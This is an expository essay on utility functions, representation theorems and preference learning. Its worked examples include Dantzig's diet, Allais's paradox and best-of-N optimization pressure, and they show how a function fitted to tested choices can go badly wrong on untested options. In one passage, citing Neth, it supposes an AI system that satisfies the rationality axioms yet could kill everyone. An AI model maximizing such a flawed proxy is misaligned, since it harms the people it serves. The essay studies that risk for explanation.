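# Why a utility function that fits every tested choice can fail under strong optimization

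## What does it mean for a utility function to agree with someone's judgements?

A utility function assigns a number to each thing a person could choose, with higher numbers for the things they prefer. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want. Engineers also use them as targets, by having a computer search for the option that scores highest. This second use is riskier because a function can match a person's judgements on every choice they have been asked about and still give its highest score to something they would find terrible.

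### Dantzig's diet

An early, harmless case comes from George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for finding the best plan under linear constraints. In the early 1950s, his doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls reasoning that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he should maximize the feeling of being full. He scored each food's fullness as its weight minus the weight of the water in it. He then used the RAND Corporation's IBM 701 to find the highest-scoring menu under 1,500 calories a day from more than 500 foods.

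The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar because the data source wrongly listed vinegar as containing no water. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes.

The bouillon is the more instructive failure because this time Dantzig reports no error in the data. Bouillon cubes are dry and low in calories, so they score well. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next menu included two pounds of bran, and after he capped bran, the menu included two pounds of blackstrap molasses.

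Dantzig never tested the score on pairs of meals before running the program. If he had compared ordinary servings of stew and salad, or bread and melon, dry weight would plausibly have picked out the more filling meal most of the time. Even if it had done so every time, the program would still have prescribed the 200 bouillon cubes. The test would have missed the problem because no sensible list of meals includes such a meal. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) concludes that a computer solves the problem as stated, without any requirements that seemed too obvious to state.

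### Putting numbers on preferences

An *option* is anything a person could choose: an outcome (stew for supper), a plan (a month of bran), or a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a *gamble* as a lottery that assigns probabilities to consequences. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines *preferring* A to B as taking A to be more desirable or choice-worthy than B. A utility function *u* represents a person's preferences if u(A) is at least as high as u(B) exactly when the person finds A at least as good as B.

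Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking of options, but for comparing gambles, the spacing between the numbers matters too. For example, a gamble with equal chances of options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one with equal chances of options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

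The usual way to get the spacing, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took up in 1944, is to ask about gambles directly. Say a person prefers stew (A) to a cheese sandwich (B), and the sandwich to no supper at all (C). Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Offer a choice between the sandwich for certain and a gamble that yields stew with probability p and no supper otherwise. When p is close to 1 the person takes the gamble, and when it is close to 0 they take the sandwich. Somewhere in between they are indifferent. If that point is a 70% chance of stew and a 30% chance of no supper, then

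u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

This is a *standard gamble*. The calculation assumes that the person values a gamble at its *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. Representation theorems state the conditions under which a person's preferences fit that assumption.

The values 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we instead assign 10 to no supper and 60 to stew, the same answer gives the sandwich a utility of 45. Any two scales that fit the same preferences over gambles are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive (here, u′ = 50u + 10). Only the zero and the unit can change, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a utility of zero doesn't mean that an option is worthless. Ratios of differences stay the same. On either scale, the step from sandwich to stew is three sevenths of the step from no supper to sandwich.

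The answer about the sandwich doesn't determine the utility of an option worse than no supper, so finding that utility takes a separate question. Let D be a day's ration of 200 bouillon cubes. If the person is indifferent between going without supper and a gamble with a 99% chance of stew and a 1% chance of D, then 0 = 0.99 + 0.01 × u(D), so u(D) is −99.

In a standard gamble, the questioner states the probabilities, but in most choices nobody does, so someone deciding whether to eat bran for a month has to supply their own probabilities of ending up in hospital. The probabilities an agent assigns before receiving evidence are its *prior*. The agent revises them as evidence comes in, and the expected utility of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the revised probabilities. Representing someone's preferences over uncertain plans therefore takes a prior as well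 as a utility function. According to Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, each prospect's utility must equal its expected utility, and the person must prefer one prospect to another only when its utility is higher.

Philosophers disagree about what the numbers in a utility function represent. On the view Wedgwood calls formalist or operational, they merely redescribe a ranking. On the realist view, they measure strength of preference, which is a fact about the person's mind. The bouillon cubes are a problem on either view, because the score produced the wrong ranking.

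### Which judgements count

In ordinary English, "prefer" can mean liking one thing more or choosing it. These can differ, as in Wedgwood's example of a person who likes cream in coffee but drinks it black on doctor's orders. Some decision theorists use the word in a third sense, to mean a judgement about which option is better. Many economists define preference as choice and call it "revealed preference". This is convenient because a person who must choose does choose, so the ranking never has gaps. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a kind of judgement that explains choice.

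Judgement is a better standard than behaviour for measuring agreement, because behaviour includes slips. In one model from *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), the subject has a real preference but sometimes picks the less preferred alternative, with a probability below one half. A utility function that fitted every pick would also fit these mistakes.

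The judgements worth fitting are those that John Rawls, in 1971, called *considered judgements*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives Rawls's conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. The person is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and doesn't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also discards judgements that people make with hesitation. He had moral judgements in mind, but someone choosing their own supper does have a stake in the answer, so there the condition about gain and loss can only mean that they want to get the comparison right. With that change, a considered judgement is a comparison of options that a person makes with care, information and time, and stands by afterwards, which excludes hasty choices such as grabbing a doughnut at five o'clock.

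Someone can meet all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement and still be confidently and grossly mistaken, and Rawls treats even firm convictions as only provisional fixed points. A utility function fitted to a person's current judgements may therefore not fit their later ones. Dantzig had a different problem, since there is no sign that he ever changed his mind about brine.

### The function the optimizer gets

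Nobody can judge every option. The *tested set* consists of the options on which someone has elicited the person's judgements. In Chambers and colleagues' set-up, an experimenter gives a subject a finite number of pairs of options, and the subject must pick one from each pair. They note that complete indifference is compatible with any picks, since an indifferent person may pick either option. A utility function that gives every option the same number would therefore fit any data. A useful definition of agreement must also require that whenever the person reports strictly preferring one option to another, the function gives the preferred option a strictly higher number.

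The *fitted function* is the utility function that someone builds from the tested set and hands over for maximization. The *true utility* is the function that would rank all options as the person's considered judgements would, if there is one. Work on AI often uses the names "proxy" and "true objective" for the pair. In OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, for example, the proxy is a reward model, a program that OpenAI trains to predict which answers people prefer, and it stands in for things that are expensive to check, such as whether an answer is helpful. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

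An *optimizer* is any process, by computer or by hand, that searches options and picks the one the fitted function scores highest. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on the first large test of the simplex method, looking for the cheapest adequate diet among 77 foods. They found one that cost $39.69 a year. The economist George Stigler, using a rougher method, had already found one for $39.93. Stigler knew that the score left things out. In a passage that Conversable Economist reproduces, he explained that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for palatability, variety and the prestige of foods. He added that nobody recommended eating the minimum-cost diet.

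### How hard the search selects

Optimization pressure measures how strongly a search selects. The simplest measure is N, the number of options searched. This suits best-of-N sampling, which draws N options at random and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't suit Dantzig's program, because the program didn't draw menus at random.

A more general approach is to measure how unlikely such a good result would have been without the search. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes the probability that a random pick would do at least as well and converts it into bits, one for each halving. Getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, a probability of 1/4. The number of bits depends on what counts as "without the search", so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts from a default distribution,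 which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

KL divergence compares whole distributions. If p is the default distribution over options and q the distribution after optimization, then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)],

in units of nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the search has changed nothing. Suppose one keeps drawing until an option lands in the top tenth by score. The KL divergence is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Taking the best of ten draws is milder, because the best of ten lands in the top tenth only about 65% of the time. For best-of-N the formula is

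KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Each option has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, in the default ranking by score. One random draw is equally likely to have any percentile, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. Since the average of ln u is −1/N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

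For N = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, and for N = 1,000 it gives 5.91, so a hundred times as many options gives roughly four times the pressure. OpenAI points out that ten nats takes an N of about 60,000, so people who want much more pressure use reinforcement learning, which changes the system's behaviour through training instead of filtering its output. OpenAI also warns that the same KL divergence may not mean the same thing under two different methods.

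Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though it is nearly exact when the same option is unlikely to be drawn twice. Their counterexample has two equally likely options, one better than the other. The KL divergence there never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without bound as N increases.

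The formula does not depend on how good the score is, so the best of 1,000 draws is 5.91 nats from the default whether the fitted function is excellent or terrible.

### Existence and specification

The puzzle about the bouillon cubes divides into two questions. The first is whether some utility function represents a person's considered judgements. The second is whether anyone can write that function down accurately enough for a powerful optimizer to maximize it.

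For any finite list of menus, if Dantzig could compare every pair and his comparisons never ran in a circle, then a utility function representing them exists. Ranking the menus from worst to best and numbering them gives such a function. But he would have to judge every menu before this method could assign any numbers, and he wanted a computer to search menus that nobody had looked at. With 500 foods, each either on or off the menu, there are about 3 × 10^150 possible menus, even ignoring quantities.

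So proving that the function exists doesn't identify it. Chambers and colleagues similarly note that decision theorists usually assume access to the agent's full preference relation, and that whether anyone can infer that relation from data is a further problem. The data may also fit more than one utility function. Wedgwood points out that when more than one fits a person's preferences, infinitely many do. Among the functions that fit everything Dantzig could have said about stew and sandwiches, some rank 200 bouillon cubes last and others rank them first.

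## Does a utility function that fits the judgements always exist?

Numbering menus from worst to best works when a person has compared every pair. Even if they have compared only some pairs, a utility function fits any finite list of strict judgements that contains no cycle. Suppose a person prefers stew to a sandwich, a sandwich to bran, and stew to salad, and has never compared salad with the sandwich or the bran. We can give 1 to any option that the person doesn't prefer to another option, cross it off, and repeat with 2, 3 and so on for the options that remain. Bran could get 1, salad 2, the sandwich 3 and stew 4. The method gets stuck only if the person prefers every remaining option to some other remaining option. We could then keep moving from each option to a worse one, and because there are finitely many options, we would eventually return to one we had already visited, so the judgements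 would contain a cycle.

These numbers put the sandwich above the salad, a judgement the person never made. Swapping the two numbers would fit just as well.

If the judgements form a cycle, no utility function fits them, because u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A) is impossible. Teaching notes from Simon Fraser University use a *money pump* to show how someone with cyclic preferences can lose money. Fred finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but strictly prefers z to x. If he holds x, he will pay a dollar to swap it for z, then swap z for y and y for x. He then has x again but one dollar less, and is willing to repeat the trades.

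The judgements must be strict, because if ties were allowed, a utility function that gives every option the same value would fit even a cycle. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) excludes ties for this reason.

### Judgements about gambles

Gambles are harder to fit because, under expected utility, a gamble's number has to be the average of its prizes' numbers. Preferring gamble A to gamble B then amounts to an inequality,

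Σ [p_A(z) − p_B(z)] · u(z) > 0,

where the sum runs over the possible prizes z. The probabilities are known and the utilities are not, so a list of judgements is a set of linear inequalities, and a computer can quickly find out whether any utilities satisfy them all. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, describe this as the standard check for a finite set of two-way choices.

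Peter Fishburn gave an equivalent test in 1975. For each pair, the test subtracts the rejected gamble's probabilities from the chosen gamble's. A utility function that fits exists unless some weighted average of these differences is zero at every prize. If a utility function fits, each difference has a positive expected utility, so any weighted average of them does too and can't be zero at every prize.

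Whether a person's answers can violate expected utility depends on the questions. Lim and Strzalecki prove that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range of amounts, expected utility fits with probability one, whatever the person answers and however many pairs of gambles they see. Each new gamble includes amounts that appear nowhere else, so their utilities can be set to fit the answer. In choices13k, the largest collection of choices between gambles, Lim and Strzalecki found no violations among 4,741 subjects when they took each subject's more frequent answer to each question. When they also required utility to increase with money, 414 of the 2,035 subjects whose questions made a violation possible committed one.

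Choices from a budget are harder to fit with a utility function, because each choice rules out a whole range of alternatives. Polisson and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in which subjects divided money between two risky assets. Hardly anyone's choices fitted any utility function exactly. When the test allowed for subjects wasting up to a tenth of their budget, more than 80% passed in the two experiments with mainly student subjects, and almost 60% passed in the third, which had a more representative sample. Around half of those who passed also fitted expected utility. Some of the failures are surely slips, so considered judgements could fit more often.

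### What the two main theorems assume

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns a person who can rank every possible gamble over a fixed set of prizes. It has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
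- *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. No prize is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable.

The person meets all four conditions if and only if they rank the gambles by the expected value of some utility function on the prizes. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The theorem takes the prizes and the probabilities as given.

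Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from a person's preferences instead of taking them as given. Savage starts from *states*, the ways the world might turn out, and *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every state. The person must rank all acts completely and transitively. Where two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome mustn't affect which act the person prefers. Outcomes must keep the same order whichever state obtains, and the event the person would rather bet on mustn't depend on the size of the prize. The person also mustn't be indifferent to everything, and the states must divide finely enough. A last, technical axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Savage concludes that the person ranks acts by expected utility, with a single prior and a utility function that is again unique apart from the choice of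 zero and unit.

Savage's theorem requires a ranking of a very large set of acts, including acts nobody could perform. One such act leaves a person in perfect health even in the state where salt has killed them.

Wedgwood sorts such axioms into two main kinds. Anyone who maximizes expected utility must satisfy the coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence. Structure axioms require a complete ranking over an infinite domain. The proofs depend on them, but a person could maximize expected utility without satisfying them. On the realist view of utility, someone with only a few preferences might therefore have a utility function even though no theorem can prove it exists.

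### Redescribing the outcomes

Both theorems leave open what counts as an outcome, which makes it easy to construct a utility function that fits. If someone picks stew over bran, bran over salad, and salad over stew, their choices form a cycle. The cycle disappears if each outcome is described together with its alternative, so that "stew when bran was on offer" and "stew when salad was on offer" are different outcomes. There are then six outcomes instead of three, and none appears in more than one choice. A function that assigns 1 to each chosen outcome and 0 to each rejected one fits perfectly, and the same method would fit choices made by flipping a coin.

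Moral philosophers have a more disciplined version of this move, called *consequentializing*. Consequentialism holds that an act is right exactly when its outcome is best. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that a rival theory that forbids lying whatever the results can be restated, roughly, as the view that each agent should treat their own lies as infinitely bad. Some philosophers have concluded that any moral theory can be restated in this way.

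Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that a fitting utility function always exists. Brown requires one fixed ranking of possible worlds, the same for every agent and every choice, and shows that some theories have none. One example is the rule that an option is permissible if it yields at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. Among options worth 100, 80 and 120, the rule permits the 100 and the 120 but forbids the 80. If a 60 replaces the 120, the rule permits both the 100 and the 80. The first case requires a ranking that puts the 100 above the 80, and the second requires one that puts them level, so no fixed ranking fits both. A ranking can fit the rule if an option's value may depend on its alternatives, but then many different rankings fit equally well, and Brown objects that there is no longer any single thing to maximize.

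*The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Kantian and Aristotelian ethics cannot be restated as a substantive form of consequentialism with the same verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that the restated theories are gimmicky.

Rich descriptions also undermine the theorems that are supposed to supply the utility function. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that if an outcome includes everything the person cares about, the gambles that von Neumann and Morgenstern need may be ill-defined. For example, "a sandwich accepted when stew was on offer" can't be a prize in a gamble where nobody offered stew. Making descriptions rich enough to stop judgements from conflicting can therefore leave few gambles for the theorems to apply to.

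### Trading the prior against the utility function

A second freedom remains even when the outcomes stay fixed. Suppose a person must choose between salty broth and plain stew without knowing whether their kidneys are sound or weak. Broth means a delicious meal if the kidneys are sound and hospital if they are weak. Stew is just stew. Here are two ways to represent the person:

| | Probability (sound, weak) | Utility of broth (sound, weak) | Utility of stew (sound, weak) | Expected utility (broth, stew) |
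|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.9, 0.1 | 10, −20 | 4, 4 | 7, 4 |
| Second pair | 0.5, 0.5 | 18, −4 | 7.2, 0.8 | 7, 4 |

In the first pair, the person thinks weak kidneys unlikely and dreads hospital. In the second, they think weak and sound kidneys equally likely but care much less about anything that happens if their kidneys are weak. We get the second pair from the first by multiplying the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one: 0.9/0.5 for sound kidneys and 0.1/0.5 for weak. This keeps probability times utility the same in each state, so the two pairs agree on every possible choice, including choices between meals nobody has thought of yet.

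The second utility function is *state-dependent* because it values stew at 7.2 in one state and 0.8 in the other. Savage's theorem gives a single prior only if we also assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and we can't confirm that assumption from the person's choices.

The two pairs also go on agreeing if both update on the same test result by the same rule. They can disagree when somebody replaces the prior but keeps the utilities. Suppose a doctor supplies better statistics, a 70% chance of sound kidneys and a 30% chance of weak ones. With the first pair's utilities, broth now scores 1 and stew 4. With the second pair's, broth scores 11.4 and stew 5.28. The first pair now recommends stew and the second recommends broth, although both matched every judgement. Anyone who fits a utility function to choices and then plugs in somebody else's probabilities is therefore relying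 on a split between probability and utility that the choices didn't determine.

### Allais and Ellsberg

Neither freedom, used in moderation, makes every pattern of judgement fit. The most famous failure comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, sets out the two choices:

- (a) $1 million for certain, or (b) a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
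- (c) an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing, or (d) a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

Experimenters have repeatedly found that the most common combination is (a) and (d). If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing (a) requires 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m), and choosing (d) requires the reverse. Fishburn's test gives the same answer. Going from (b) to (a) adds 11 percentage points to $1 million and removes 10 from $5 million and 1 from nothing. Going from (c) to (d) makes the opposite changes, so the two differences cancel.

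Yet a program that checked these two choices against von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms one at a time would find no violation. Independence links both choices to a third, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, and the person hasn't made that choice. Lim and Strzalecki use such cases to show that the usual axioms can all hold on a finite data set that no utility function fits. Checking directly for a fit is more reliable and, they show, easier than checking the stronger axioms that would guarantee one.

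Preferences can also reverse when both chances of winning shrink in proportion. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Machina reports, 86% of subjects preferred a 90% chance of $3,000 to a 45% chance of $6,000. When the chances were 0.2% and 0.1%, 73% preferred the $6,000. Random slips could explain some of this change, because the difference in expected utility is 450 times smaller in the second choice and so easier to reverse by accident. In Lim and Strzalecki's model, slips can't explain Allais's pattern in the same way. The difference in expected utility between (a) and (b) equals that between (c) and (d), so slips should be equally common in both choices.

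Defenders of expected utility predicted that people would change their answers once someone explained the conflict. According to Machina, experiments refuted this prediction fairly convincingly. So some people apparently make considered judgements about gambles that no expected-utility function fits.

The standard gamble can also produce different utility functions for the same person. If a person maximizes expected utility, the questioner should recover the same function whatever probability the questions use. But Machina reports an almost universal tendency for questions with higher probabilities to produce higher utility curves. The sandwich that scored 0.7 could therefore score higher if the questions used higher probabilities.

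In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a pattern of choices that no single prior can fit. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black to be more probable than red, because both bets win on yellow and its probability cancels out. State-dependent utility doesn't help, because the value of winning on yellow cancels out too.

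Redescribing the outcomes would help in both cases. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may well feel worse than ending up with nothing after a long shot. If these count as different outcomes, Allais's choices no longer conflict. That difference in feeling is reasonable to care about, but someone has to decide which differences are real, because if we treat every difference as real, we can fit a utility function to any choices.

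### A fit near every gamble and none overall

People who choose as Allais's subjects did can still rank all gambles consistently. Each gamble can be given a score that reflects its rank, so they have a utility function in the broad sense, but the score isn't an average of the utilities of the prizes. *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom* (Machina, 1982) shows how much of expected utility analysis still holds if the ranking is only *smooth*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities change the score in a nearly linear way.

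For example, suppose a person scores a gamble as

V = P($1m) + 1.2 × P($5m) + 2q²,

where q is the chance of winning anything at all. The four gambles (a) to (d) score 3, 2.97, 0.134 and 0.14, so the person chooses (a) and (d), as Allais's subjects did. To see how they evaluate small changes, ask how fast V rises as probability moves from nothing to each prize. The rate is 1 + 4q for $1 million and 1.2 + 4q for $5 million. These rates act as a *local utility function*. Close to any given gamble, the person ranks small changes almost exactly as an expected-utility maximizer with those utilities would.

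The local function depends on the starting point. At the certain million, where q = 1, the two prizes are worth 5 and 5.2, so $5 million is worth 4% more than $1 million. At gamble (d), where q = 0.1, they are worth 1.4 and 1.6, a difference of 14%. Allais's pattern requires the difference to be below 10% in the first choice and above 10% in the second, so no single function can fit both choices. In general, V(F) − V(F₀) equals the change in the expectation of U(x; F₀), the local function at F₀, plus an error that becomes negligible for small enough moves from F₀. Bardsley (1993) notes in *Local utility functions* that the local function changes when the risk changes a lot.

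A tester who asks only about gambles close to the person's present situation could therefore find an expected-utility function that fits almost perfectly and see no sign that it fails elsewhere. In principle, the tester could recover the person's ranking exactly by measuring the local function along the whole path from one gamble to another and adding up the changes. That takes far more questions than one standard gamble for each prize.

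### Preferences with gaps

Completeness may be the least realistic axiom. Someone choosing between a job near their ageing parents and a more interesting one abroad may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for either job would make them prefer it. Often it wouldn't, and then they have a *preferential gap*. They may still have to pick one, but that doesn't mean they find the two equally good.

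A utility function can't represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or in some order. It can still agree with all of the person's strict judgements, as the numbering of stew and salad did, but it also ranks the options that the person leaves unranked. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, represent preferences with gaps by a set of expected utilities. The person prefers A to B when every member of the set ranks A higher, and has a gap when the members rank them differently. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops state-independence as well, and derives a set of priors, each paired with a state-dependent utility function. An optimizer that needs one score for each option must choose among the members of such a set, and the person's preferences don't determine which.

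Schwarz describes a well-known argument for filling the gaps, which also appears in Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and elsewhere. Anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility breaks an axiom, and anyone who breaks an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than they could have been. Only the first step is a theorem. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's result nor Savage's includes anything about losses. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain a person's probabilities, not their preferences. The complete class theorem is also about avoiding inferior policies, but it assumes complete preferences.

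So the case for completeness rests on the money pump itself. The job near the parents is A, the same job with $100 less is A−, and the job abroad is B. The person prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of them. They start with A, swap it for B, and then swap B for A−. Their preferences permit both swaps, but they end up with A− when they could have kept A.

Unlike Fred, though, they never had to make either swap. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down, so after giving up A, they refuse A−. This policy protects them from every such pump, without ever making them act against a preference, if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming and they can plan ahead. If they don't know which trades are coming, they may still lose, but then one can blame their ignorance instead of the gap. Gustafsson's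 pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't directly apply to someone who has gaps.

But under this policy, whether the person will accept A− depends on whether they once turned down A, so no function of the jobs alone predicts what they will do. One could restore a fit by including the history in the outcomes, but that is redescription again. Schwarz also raises a difficulty for money pumps in general. They need the same outcome to occur at several points in a series of choices, but if people care about how they came to have something, having it may not be the same outcome each time.

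### Obeying the axioms

An agent that manages to satisfy every axiom maximizes some utility function, but the axioms don't restrict which one. For this reason, Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, rejects one reply to the problem of bad proxies, which is that nobody needs to write a utility function down because anyone who satisfies the axioms already has one. Neth gives the example of an AI system that is known to satisfy the axioms but could still kill everyone.

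Dantzig's program is a lower-stakes example of the same point. Its ranking of menus by dry weight was complete and had no cycles, so the program was coherent even when it prescribed 200 bouillon cubes. Anything that maximizes a fixed proxy is coherent in this sense, however bad the proxy is.

Another option is to build a system that obeys the axioms and also learns what people prefer. Neth doubts that this is easier than constructing a good proxy. Under the assumptions of the representation theorems, learning someone's preferences is the same task as learning their utility function.

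## How much do the tested choices settle about untested options?

Suppose someone is salting a very large pot of soup, and the options differ only in x, the number of teaspoons of salt. The person's true utility is x up to 10 teaspoons and 30 − 2x beyond that, so each teaspoon up to the tenth adds 1 to utility and each one after that subtracts 2. A tester prepares the eleven soups with 0 to 10 teaspoons and asks which soup the person prefers in each of the 11 × 10/2 = 55 pairs. The person prefers the saltier soup every time, so the tester concludes that utility is x.

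| Teaspoons of salt | Fitted function | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −170 |

The fitted function agrees with all 55 judgements. An optimizer that can add at most 10 teaspoons does what the person wants. If it can add up to 12, it adds 12, and the true utility is 6. Its *regret*, the true utility lost by not taking the best available option, is 4. If it can add up to 100, it adds 100, and the true utility is −170, with a regret of 180.

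The person has already compared every pair, so repeating the questions wouldn't help, but adding a soup with 11 teaspoons would. Its true utility is 8, so the person would rank it below the soups with 9 and 10 teaspoons and level with the soup with 8. Even then, the function would agree with 63 of the 66 comparisons, and a tester who accepted 95% agreement would pass it.

The 55 answers don't favour x over the true function, since both fit them perfectly. A function that levels off at 10 also fits perfectly, as does one that dips somewhere between 3 and 4 teaspoons. Anyone who prefers x must have another reason, such as its simplicity.

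### What expected utility adds

A tester can infer much more from each answer by assuming that the person's preferences have some structure. If their preferences over gambles obey expected utility, one standard gamble for each prize between the best and the worst fixes the ranking of every gamble over those prizes. With ten prizes, eight answers therefore settle infinitely many comparisons. For example, the answer that put the sandwich at 0.7 also implies that the person prefers an even chance of a sandwich or no supper (expected utility 0.35) to a 30% chance of stew (0.30).

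Chambers and colleagues point out that answers about a small region of gambles are enough to infer how a person ranks all gambles, as long as the chances of all the prizes vary within that region. For example, a tester could ask only about gambles that give every prize a roughly equal chance and still work out how the person ranks a gamble with a 99% chance of the worst prize. This inference depends on the independence axiom, so it would fail for someone who chooses as Allais's subjects did.

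A tester still has to ask separately about a new prize, such as the day's ration of bouillon cubes. Expected utility lets the tester extrapolate to new mixtures of old prizes, but the bouillon cubes are not a mixture of stew and sandwiches.

### Learning a preference from finitely many answers

Chambers and colleagues use weaker assumptions and ask whether an experimenter, Alice, can pick preference relations that converge to the real preference of her subject, Bob. After each of Bob's answers, Alice picks a relation from the class she considers possible that fits all his answers so far. Many will fit, and she may pick any of them.

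They do if the questions and the class of preferences meet certain conditions. The options Alice uses must eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and she must eventually ask about every pair of the options she uses. The preferences must be *continuous*, meaning that if Bob strictly prefers x to y, he also strictly prefers every option close enough to x over every option close enough to y. They must also be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option within any given distance of x, however small, is strictly better than some option within that distance of y. This excludes total indifference. The class must also be *closed*, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class converges to a preference, that preference is in the class too.

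A similar result holds if Bob sometimes makes mistakes, as long as Alice draws the pairs at random and picks the preference that disagrees with the fewest of his answers. As the number of answers grows, the probability that her error is below any given size approaches one.

Without closedness, estimation can fail completely. *Supplement to "Recovering Preferences from Finite Data"* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives an example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and Alice allows every preference that is continuous, transitive and locally strict. If she had Bob's answers to the whole infinite list of questions, she could identify his preference exactly. But she can also fit any finite number of his answers with a function that gives the tested options values between −½ and ½, in the order Bob ranks them. Between each pair of neighbouring tested options, the function goes up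 to 1 a third of the way along and down to −1 two thirds of the way along, with straight lines joining the points. As Alice asks more questions, the spikes get closer together, until every option has near neighbours that score 1 and others that score −1. The fitted preferences therefore converge to total indifference, whatever Bob really prefers.

An optimizer with this function would never pick a tested option, because those score at most ½ and some untested ones score 1. If Bob prefers larger numbers, one of the top-scoring options is close to 0, his least favourite.

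So Alice has to exclude such functions before she starts. One way is to assume that Bob prefers more of every good, which economists call *monotonicity*. *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (Kubler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2020) shows that, under this assumption, a finite number of answers can settle comparisons she never offered him. Suppose Bob strictly prefers one basket of goods, x, to another, y. As Alice's questions fill up the space of baskets, she will eventually offer him a choice between a basket with slightly less of everything than x and one with slightly more of everything than y, and he will choose the first. Every monotone preference that fits this answer must rank x above y. With enough answers, she can settle all but an arbitrarily small share of the comparisons.

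In the soup example, the tester would be wrong to assume monotonicity. All 55 answers support it, but it is false above 10 teaspoons. Kubler and colleagues face a related difficulty when they extend their result to what consumers buy at different prices. This requires a further condition that limits how abruptly the preferences can vary. They remark that the result fails without this condition, and that no finite number of observations can test whether it holds.

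### Convergence on a bounded range

Whether Alice's convergence protects against extreme options depends on whether the options are bounded. Chambers and colleagues treat utility functions as converging when they converge uniformly on every compact set, which for quantities of goods means every closed and bounded range. The number of questions needed for a given accuracy can therefore depend on the range, and there may be no single number that is enough for every range. When the set of options is unbounded, their measure of distance between preferences in effect adds a single point at infinity and treats all very remote options as close to it, so disagreements about those options add little to the measured distance.

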